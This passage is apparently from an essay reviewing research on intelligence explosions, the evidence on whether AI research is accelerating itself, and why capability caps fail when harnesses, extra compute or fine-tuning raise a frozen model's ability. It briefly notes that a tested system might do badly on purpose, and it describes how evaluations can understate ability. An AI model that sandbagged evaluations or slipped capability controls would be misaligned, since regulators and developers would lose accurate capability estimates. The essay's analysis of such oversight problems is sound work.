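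Eth and Davidson mention another way to avoid an explosion. People might slow research down whenever it seemed too fast and speed it up whenever it seemed too slow, keeping growth roughly exponential. Many countries did something like this with Covid-19, tightening and loosening their rules so that each infected person infected about one other. This would control how fast AI improves, but AI would keep getting more capable rather than reaching a plateau.

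### A gain takes time to return

Burtsev (2026) also uses a reproduction number, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Suppose one of two identical laboratories that share nothing gets slightly ahead by luck. Its better AI speeds up its research, which increases the lead. But the laboratory has also used up some of the easier discoveries, which reduces the lead. The recursive reproduction number, *R*, is the first effect divided by the second, so the lead grows if *R* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. For example, if a small lead raises research productivity by 15 per cent and makes further research 10 per cent harder, *R* is 1.5 and the lead grows.

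An AI's work speeds up self-improvement only to the extent that the results go into the next system. If an AI has ten good ideas but the laboratory can test only four, the other six don't improve its successor. Burtsev therefore multiplies the potential speed-up by the fraction that survives testing, training and deployment. That fraction can be high even when people do much of the work, provided they check and use the AI's results efficiently.

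A gain also takes time to return. Developers have to train, test and install a successor before it can help with research, and over each such cycle a lead can be multiplied by *R* at most. The growth rate of the lead therefore cannot exceed ln(*R*) divided by the delay, where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the delay is half a year:

- If *R* is 1.5, ln(*R*) is 0.405 and the limit is 0.81 a year. The lead takes at least 10 months to double.
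- If *R* is 3, ln(*R*) is 1.10 and the limit is 2.2 a year. The lead takes at least 4 months to double.

More researchers or chips can bring growth closer to the limit, but not beyond it unless they shorten the cycle. With a delay of one month, the minimum doubling times would fall to 7 weeks and 19 days. Fermi's pile followed the same rule, with a *k* barely above 1 and a delay of about a tenth of a second.

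Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this delay the generation time and uses an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show why it matters so much. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Computer speed becomes infinite after four years, but only because the rounds can become arbitrarily short. If each round must take some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so speed stays finite.

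Setting a minimum time for each round makes a large difference to Eth and Davidson's toy model. If each round doubles efficiency and takes at least a month, efficiency has risen 64-fold by month 8, when it would reach infinity in the original model. That is still a huge change. Growth could also be faster than exponential despite the minimum, because each round might bring a larger improvement than the last.

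Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time each round of self-improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, but these are a small part of what makes AI better at research. Others take months, such as designing a better way to train a model, or decades, such as replacing today's chip-making machines. He sketches an explosion in which growth starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as machines take over, settles at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and then levels off.

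### From 72 years to less than six months

Burtsev runs his model with different strengths of feedback. Capability goes from 0, today's level, to a ceiling of 1, with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research gets harder as capability approaches the ceiling, and gains take half a year to feed back into research. He sets the pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, a date broadly in line with recent expert surveys. The peak values of *R* below follow from his formulas.

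| Feedback | Peak *R* | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Slight | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Considerable | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of research to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured either directly. The levels for AGI and superintelligence are also arbitrary, so we can't use the table to predict which takeoff to expect. It does show that feedback has a much larger effect on the time after AGI than on the time before it. Strong feedback brings AGI forward by about 20 years and superintelligence by 91. Two forecasters who roughly agree about when AGI will arrive could therefore disagree widely about how much time people would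 have after that to stop.

### Fast can be stable, and slow can be unstable

In Burtsev's model, AI can improve quickly without being close to a runaway. With moderate feedback, *R* is above 1 only from about 0.11 to 0.30 on the capability scale, and it is back below 1 by the time AGI arrives. The whole passage from AGI to superintelligence is therefore stable, meaning that a small lead would fade, yet it takes 12 years instead of 72. More outside effort would shorten it further without changing *R* at any given level of capability.

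Slow progress can also be unstable. With an *R* of 1.5 again and a half-year delay, a lead doubles in about 10 months when research is extremely fast. At the starting pace and difficulty in Burtsev's scenarios, the lead takes about 18 years to double with the same *R*. People watching such a system would see nothing unusual for a long time, although it was already past the threshold. If they then put far more effort into research, the growth that had taken 18 years could take less than one.

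We therefore cannot tell from benchmark scores alone how close AI is to a runaway. Ord reaches a similar conclusion from different equations. If an AI measure grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, its growth is accelerating, but it isn't necessarily heading for infinity. He suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times. Burtsev would want to know whether gains in research ability are becoming more effective at producing further gains.

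A system with an *R* below 1 is "stable" only in the sense that it doesn't amplify small gains. It can still reach superintelligence, as it does in two of Burtsev's five scenarios.

### An explosion can end by itself

In Burtsev's model, research becomes harder without limit as capability approaches the ceiling, while the feedback stays bounded. *R* must therefore eventually fall below 1, after which progress slows toward a natural plateau at a level nobody chose. With considerable feedback, *R* falls below 1 at a capability of about 0.67, between AGI and superintelligence, and with strong feedback at about 0.87, when superintelligence has already arrived.

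Burtsev assumes the ceiling, so the model shows how an explosion could end but isn't evidence of where. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data, and thinks an explosion might stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself. Eth and Davidson also expect a limit on what fixed hardware can do, but they see no good reason for it to be only slightly above the first AI that can automate AI research, just as people were the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science but are presumably not the cleverest possible.

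Even if AI leveled off at a convenient level of capability, it might not stay there. Burtsev's ceiling applies to only one way of building AI. A new architecture or training method could raise the ceiling, which makes research easier again and can push *R* back above 1. There could be several explosions separated by quiet periods, and people could easily mistake a quiet period for AI's limit.

### Several laboratories together

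Hanson argued that progress comes from many contributors who build on each other's work. Burtsev's model has a version of this, in which advances in one laboratory also help the others. Laboratories that are each well below the threshold for a runaway can therefore exceed it together. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 and also pick up half of each other's advances. If the first laboratory makes an advance of size 1, the next round brings 0.7 there and 0.5 in the second laboratory, or 1.2 in total. The round after that brings 1.44.

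A regulator who tested the laboratories one at a time would pass both. But the number for the whole network determines whether advances fade, and it depends on how freely ideas, people and software move between laboratories. If each laboratory picked up only a fifth of the other's advances, the joint number would be 0.9, so advances would fade.

Burtsev compares three illustrative networks. In an open one, where laboratories share a great deal, the first superintelligence arrives 2.8 years after the first AGI. Where laboratories work in secret, it takes 6.1 years, even though they make more effort and have a shorter delay. Rival blocs make still more effort and reach AGI soonest of the three, after 9 years, but then take another 4.5 years to reach superintelligence. These numbers are invented too, and secrecy has other drawbacks, such as making it harder for outsiders to see what a laboratory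 has built. But the comparison shows that limiting each developer's effort does not necessarily limit the feedback between developers.

### What happens if research stops?

All of this concerns AI that is still improving. A plateau would require it to stop, and Burtsev's main equation implies something simple about that case. In words, it is:

speed of progress = outside research effort × ease of further research × boost from AI

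If the outside effort is zero, the speed of progress is zero at any level of capability, however large the boost from AI and however far *R* is above 1. If someone made the AI slightly better and then stopped research again, the extra capability would neither grow nor fade.

This conclusion is a deduction from Burtsev's equation. He does not draw it himself, and he assumes throughout that some outside effort continues. But if the deduction is right, the instability comes from the frontier moving, and high capability alone does not make a system unstable. The argument that people cannot hold AI near a runaway therefore depends on its fourth premise, that somebody keeps trying to advance AI.

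Burtsev's equation leaves out the case in which AI drives its own improvement. It multiplies the AI's contribution by the outside effort, so an AI that nobody helps achieves nothing. This is reasonable while people still run the laboratory, but in Eth and Davidson's model, AI does all the research after automation, and removing every human researcher would change nothing. To stop progress, people would have to take away the computers that the AI uses for research or make sure that it used them for something else. Jafari and colleagues treat this as a control problem, and prove that limits on power and computing, along with tests that a system must pass before it goes further, can keep capability below a chosen bound. The proof assumes that the controls act on everything that drives growth.

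It also matters whether the research stops completely. In Burtsev's scenario with strong feedback, superintelligence follows AGI in less than six months if outside effort stays at its normal level. If that effort falls to one hundredth of normal on the day AGI arrives, a rough calculation from his equation gives about three years. The time does not increase a hundredfold, to 45 years, because the AI's own contribution keeps growing and the half-year delay, which is the main constraint at normal effort, stays the same.

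## How close is today's AI research to accelerating itself?

The best public estimate is that AI research is not yet accelerating itself, but the margin is small and the data are weak. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues quantified their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many test scores into one number. They estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Each point seems to have raised productivity by about 9 per cent since early 2025, when coding agents (AI systems that write and run code largely by themselves) became available.

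### Where the two figures come from

The 15 per cent figure comes from following a small gain once around the feedback loop. When developers double the computing power used in training, a model's index score rises by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as the same percentage gain in computing power, so one per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point. They also estimate that one per cent more research effort eventually brings one per cent more efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if each 0.065-point gain increases research effort by one per cent, or about 15 per cent for a whole point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching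 to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

This threshold depends heavily on how fast efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain a year, but they also list estimates ranging from 2.5-fold for training at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs still triple, a 2.5-fold gain raises the threshold to 18 per cent, while a tenfold gain lowers it to 7 per cent, in which case AI research would already be accelerating itself.

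Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI to write code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share is, so Cunningham and colleagues leave it out.

The 9 per cent comes from a survey in April 2026, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all, and a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that it slowed experienced programmers down. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be about ninefold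 to reach the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. That estimate, also self-reported, would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research, because research also needs chips, which faster engineers don't provide.

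But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the return has been rising. If the first eight points had made engineers only 20 per cent more productive, the last eight would account for the rest of the fourfold gain, at about 16 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Existing studies do not report productivity in enough detail to rule this out.

One direct test suggests the feedback is still weak. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who work on the same problem told METR that each 1 per cent of extra speed takes roughly $2,500 of their labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run on one problem, so they show only that AI can exhaust the easy improvements quickly.

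### Do current trends lead to acceleration later?

The 9 per cent describes research as people do it now. In October 2026 Tadepalli asked where recent trends would lead if AI kept taking over more research tasks. In his model, both efficiency (research per unit of computing power) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) must grow fast enough. He compares the growth of each with that of research staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year, to get a return that must exceed 1.

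Efficiency only just passes, with a return of 1.07. Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to one that measures the fall in computing power needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a graduate-level science test. That estimate alone would give a return of about 1.4. The lowest estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would give about 0.1.

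Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks and a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes in half its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. He uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate how much research work consists of tasks too long for AI, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. His estimate of the capability return is 3.45.

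The 60 per cent figure is based on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to every task over one hour, the figure falls to 30 per cent, although the capability return would still be about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from ranges based on the published evidence. In 49 per cent of the sets, both returns exceeded 1. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the sets. None of the fifth of sets with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

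Tadepalli's result is compatible with the 9 per cent estimate, because AI research could be below the threshold today and cross it as AI does more of the work.

Eth and Davidson start later still, when AI does all AI research and progress accelerates if *r*, their measure of the returns to research, is above 1. In March 2025 they collected estimates of *r* from several fields, mostly made by Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimates were:

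- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation
- 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant to advanced AI. They raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 because these records omit improvements made after training and entirely new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew throughout the period, but would not grow in an explosion on fixed hardware. They put the chance of such an explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI can do all AI research and nobody steps in to slow it down.

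Other forecasters have been more doubtful about the near future. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent.

### Could a shortage of experiments prevent it?

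AI researchers test ideas by training models, and adding copies of an AI researcher doesn't add chips to train them on. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They looked at how companies changed their mix of the two as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of computing power to staff when their relative price changes by one per cent. If it is above 1, labour can largely make up for missing computing power, and an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is possible. If it is below 1, extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing. Progress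 could then explode only if ideas became so much easier to find that even a constant number of human researchers would cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research computing power alike, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could replace it easily. When they instead counted the experiments each company could run at the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace experiments. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, while the largest models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive.

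Neither result is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the estimate that supports a bottleneck.

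Eth and Davidson had already argued that AI could find ways around a shortage of computing power. With more efficient algorithms, each experiment needs less computing power, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. A large AI workforce could also find design errors before an experiment starts and stop the experiment once the result is clear.

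Whitfill and Wu's equations give reasons to doubt the first two of these arguments. Better algorithms make computing power go equally further in experiments and in the largest models, so the number of full-size experiments researchers can run stays the same. Experimenting on models a thousandth of the size would let them run a thousand times as many experiments, but that is a one-time gain. To sustain an acceleration this way, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will behave from ever smaller ones.

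The history of algorithms gives some support to the idea of a bottleneck. Tadepalli cites an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues of how AI training became about 6,900 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700, and changes that help at any scale account for only the remaining factor of 2.6. If computing power had stopped growing, much of this progress might never have happened. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more computing power every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that with fixed hardware, developers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

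Whitfill and Wu are now among Cunningham's co-authors, and the group calls their results inconclusive. It suggests an experiment in which companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### What the companies report about themselves

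The AI companies could answer many of these questions, but they publish little, and each uses its own measures. The figures below come from the companies themselves unless another source is named.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) divide Anthropic's research into 378 kinds of task, weight each by the staff time spent on it, and rate how far AI has automated it. Anthropic says that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 per cent of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to rate the tasks. As Tadepalli notes, it has not published the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the 26 per cent figure.

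Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the report it publishes with a new model, finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. That is consistent with Claude leading 26 per cent of the work. Even if Claude did its share instantly and at no cost, the staff would still have to do the other 74 per cent, and moving everyone onto that work would make research about 35 per cent faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead. But the share of work that AI leads can rise sharply while the pace of research stays well short of double.

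Other Anthropic measures have risen even faster than the pace of research. The amount of code each engineer adds per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not necessarily mean more research. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This result matters more than the amount of code because choosing well is part of research taste, which an Automated Coder may lack.

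OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that over half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI has a useful assistant, but its data do not yet show the steady improvement that a strengthening feedback loop should produce.

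None of these measures can be compared directly with the 15 per cent threshold. To make that comparison, a company would have to show how much more research it gets from each additional point of capability.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Fermi's team knew that the nuclear pile had become self-sustaining when the radiation no longer levelled off. This test doesn't work for AI, because companies keep adding staff and chips, so capability rises whether or not AI progress has become self-sustaining.

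The crossing into instability is hard to see in Burtsev's model too, because a system that has just become unstable looks much like one that is accelerating in the ordinary way. With a reproduction number of 1.05, his starting pace of research and a half-year delay, a lead would take about 170 years to double. At ten times that pace, it would still take about 24 years. This slow start leaves time to respond only if somebody is measuring the feedback itself.

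Current measurements are too coarse to distinguish 9 from 15 per cent a point. Between two models as close as Opus 4.7 and 4.8, that gap is a 6 per cent difference in research productivity. Surveys in which people report anything from a 1.4-fold to a fourfold gain cannot detect a difference that small. The calculation behind the 15 per cent also assumes that efficiency is growing at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect that assumption to hold once AI research starts to accelerate itself, so the threshold is least reliable in the period when people would most need it.

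The first acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to start in areas where computers can easily check the results, such as software and mathematics. Algorithms could then improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy hardly changed, and anyone watching economic output would miss it.

They ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. There are no public figures for what companies spend on running AI to do research. Tadepalli would start with algorithmic efficiency. In his simulations, knowing its growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. Burtsev would also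 measure how long an improvement takes to reach the next system and how much of it spreads to other laboratories.

Companies may not want to publish figures that would help their competitors. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies instead report their software progress regularly to trusted outsiders. Without an arrangement like this, the company whose research crossed the threshold would probably be the first to know, though it might not be sure.

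## Can a finished system be kept at the capability it was built with?

A developer can easily stop a finished model from changing. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and nobody has to alter them once training ends. But what the model can do also depends on how long people let it work, what software they run it in and how many copies they run. An Automated Coder that a company froze in January could do more by December if the company gave it better tools.

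### One model, two scores

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out each game's rules and goal by exploring, and then reach the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in the other.

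The two set-ups used different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model its task, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between one move and the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

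In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how these features affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

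Astra's two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum and about 80 at low. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

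The gap shows that a fixed model's measured ability can depend heavily on software that people can replace in an afternoon. Astra could evidently work out the games, but the Standard harness made it lose much of what it had worked out, so the 62.7 per cent score may underestimate the ability Astra already had, rather than the adapter having improved it. Either way, the problem for a capability cap is much the same, because a regulator who had tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have approved it on a score of 63 per cent when users with the adapter would have got nearly 100.

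OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. If people do about as well on the non-public games that ARC Prize used for Astra, Astra without any reasoning scores below the average tester in one harness and far above in the other.

The gap also does not show that software matters more than the model. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 with Sol's 7.8, which is still a very large improvement from a new model. However, The Next Web also reports that with a harness written by Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent to clearing every level, although the score rewards clearing levels in few moves, which is harder than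 just clearing them. Nvidia did not build that model, so a developer that freezes its own model may have little control over what other people get out of it.

### What can people change without changing the model?

The simplest change is to let the model work for longer. An AI agent can use the extra time for one long attempt, in which it explores and corrects its mistakes, or for many short attempts, of which only one has to succeed. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports tests in which agents could use more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) than usual. About 8 per cent of the institute's cyber tasks required at least 10 million tokens. One simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, required at least 30 million. For current frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased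 the length of the cyber tasks they could complete 80 per cent of the time from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

Extra time doesn't help on every task. On a test of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Newer models also gain more from extra time than older ones, so a limit that makes little difference to today's models could hide much of what the next ones can do.

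Better software can improve a model's performance by giving it a web browser, a place to store intermediate results, or a second look at its own answer. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) suggests that calling a model repeatedly may act like giving it more capacity, because it can build on its earlier results, and may also let it catch errors. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed such gains as the extra training compute needed to match them. For most of the techniques they surveyed, this was more than a fivefold increase, and for some it was more than twentyfold.

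Better software may widen what a model can do or only make it more reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem once in every 20 attempts on average. Given 64 attempts, it has about a 96 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once, so a harness that leads it to the answer on the first attempt has made an existing ability more reliable. A harness adds a new ability when it leads the model to an answer that the model would not have reached without it in any number of attempts.

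Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested small open models this way and found mostly the first kind of gain. In a test of predicting criminal charges, a better harness helped a model with 20 billion parameters beat one six times its size by 16 points on the first attempt. With 64 attempts each, the larger model led by 60 to 56 per cent. On hard questions that require searching for several facts, none of 40 harnesses raised a model with 8 billion parameters to the level of one with 32 billion. Fixed parameters therefore seem to set a limit, at least for small models and the harnesses people have tried.

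Software can also give a model information it would otherwise lack. One of these questions depended on the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the page it needed in 128 attempts. The improved harness instead searched for what the first search had found. It found the page 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

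Some evidence suggests that better harnesses help less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds this on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores on such tests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, range from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent depending on the harness. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scores 76.8 per cent in a harness of roughly 100 lines of code and 77.6 per cent in a much more elaborate one. Astra is an exception, since it gained 36 points when it was among the strongest models in the world. Perhaps good models need little help from a harness, but a poor one can still hold them back badly.

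AI systems can write this software themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 49 per cent on four tests without one. With the best harness, it beat a much larger model that had none. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model revises its own harness without help from a stronger one. The model works through a set of tasks, the system groups its failures by type, and the model proposes small changes to the harness. The system keeps only the changes that pass a test, then repeats the cycle. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), one copy of a model supervises another, using guidance taken from an already improved harness. This setup averages 81.1 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for a single copy in a simple harness. A frozen model can therefore take part in a limited kind of self-improvement.

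Further training changes the parameters, so in a strict sense it produces a different system. But anyone who has the parameters can do it, and Davidson and colleagues put the typical cost at less than 1 per cent of the cost of the original training. AI agents can now do some of this work too. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), agents trained a small open model further and raised its average score by 0.2 to 4.3 points, depending on their harness. These are small gains from single runs. A company can prevent outsiders from training its model further by keeping the parameters on its own servers, but not once it has published them.

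Finally, people can run more copies of a model, or run it on faster chips. Each copy is as capable as the original, but a group of copies may be more capable. The hundreds of thousands of copies in Eth and Davidson's estimate would be a larger research workforce than any company has today. But, as Tadepalli objects, more copies can't always make up for a lack of ability. Copies help most with work that people can divide up and check.

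### Why is "human level" hard to hit?

Suppose that 100 is the level of a skilled professional, and that a system scores 220 in mathematics, 130 in programming, 40 in managing a long project and 10 in noticing that a customer is lying. Its average is 100, but none of its four abilities is at that level. The system would have been of little use in most jobs if its developers had stopped when the first ability reached 100, but if they continue until the last one does, the other three may be far beyond any person.

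Real systems have similarly uneven abilities. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but the same model scored 7.8 per cent on puzzle games that people with no special training can solve, partly because of the harness. Astra, in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. Yet The Next Web reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis initially gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor and found it worse at banking support and scientific programming. AISI finds that newer models do worse than the ones they replace on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test. Even a rule such as "nothing more capable than last year's best model" would therefore be ambiguous.

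In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether even humans have general intelligence. They think AI should specialise and aim to be superhuman in the areas it specialises in. If AI develops that way, "human level" may never describe it well.

A system's average ability matters little for safety. A system could be worse than people at most things and still be past the point where it can keep improving without them, if it were good enough at AI research. Each ability that makes AI dangerous, such as AI research, breaking into computers or deceiving people, would need its own limit.

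### What would a cap have to measure?

Training compute is the easiest thing to limit, because a regulator can count it before the system exists. But it is a poor guide to what people will do with the model afterwards. If later techniques are equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, a model trained at the limit will perform, on some tasks, like one trained with five times as much. The limit also allows more capable models as developers learn to reach a given capability with less compute.

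In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes caps on the computing power used to run AI as well as to train it, enforced partly by security features in the chips. These caps would restrict long attempts, large numbers of copies and very high speeds, but would do much less to restrict gains from better software. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the more capable one, the Provider Adapter, used about half as many tokens, so a cap on the computing power used to run Astra would have favoured it.

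**Tested abilities** are closer to what people are worried about, but a test result is only a lower bound. If the score is still rising when the tester runs out of money, nobody knows where it would have stopped. A cap based on tests would have to specify the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. If outsiders can retrain the model, the tests should include retraining. AISI is trying to work out how large a budget has to be before a test is informative. Even a thorough test can't include harnesses that haven't been written yet, so approval would have to expire, and the permitted level would have to be some way below the dangerous one. Testing is also possible only once the system exists, and a capable system might do badly on purpose.

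A third type of cap could limit **the kind of system** people build. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can have the benefits of very advanced AI without building a single general agent. He proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded time and resources. A translation service, for example, translates a document and stops. Services can also develop new services, so AI research could be almost fully automated, with one system proposing designs, another testing them and people choosing the aims. None of these systems needs to be an agent with long-term goals. Drexler's proposal limits the form AI takes but not its capability, so the services could become superhuman.

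Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and thinks people should not build systems that combine all three. They could still build a highly intelligent system that only designs proteins, or a knowledgeable general assistant that acts only when told to. He would make developers who do combine all three strictly liable for any harm, and give some legal protection to developers of more limited systems.

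The main objection to both proposals is that users can put the parts back together. Someone with a planning service, a programming service and a service that operates a web browser can connect them in a loop and leave them running. This has already happened with language models, which by themselves only produce text in response to text. The harness of about 100 lines that did so well at repairing software is enough to turn such a model into an agent.

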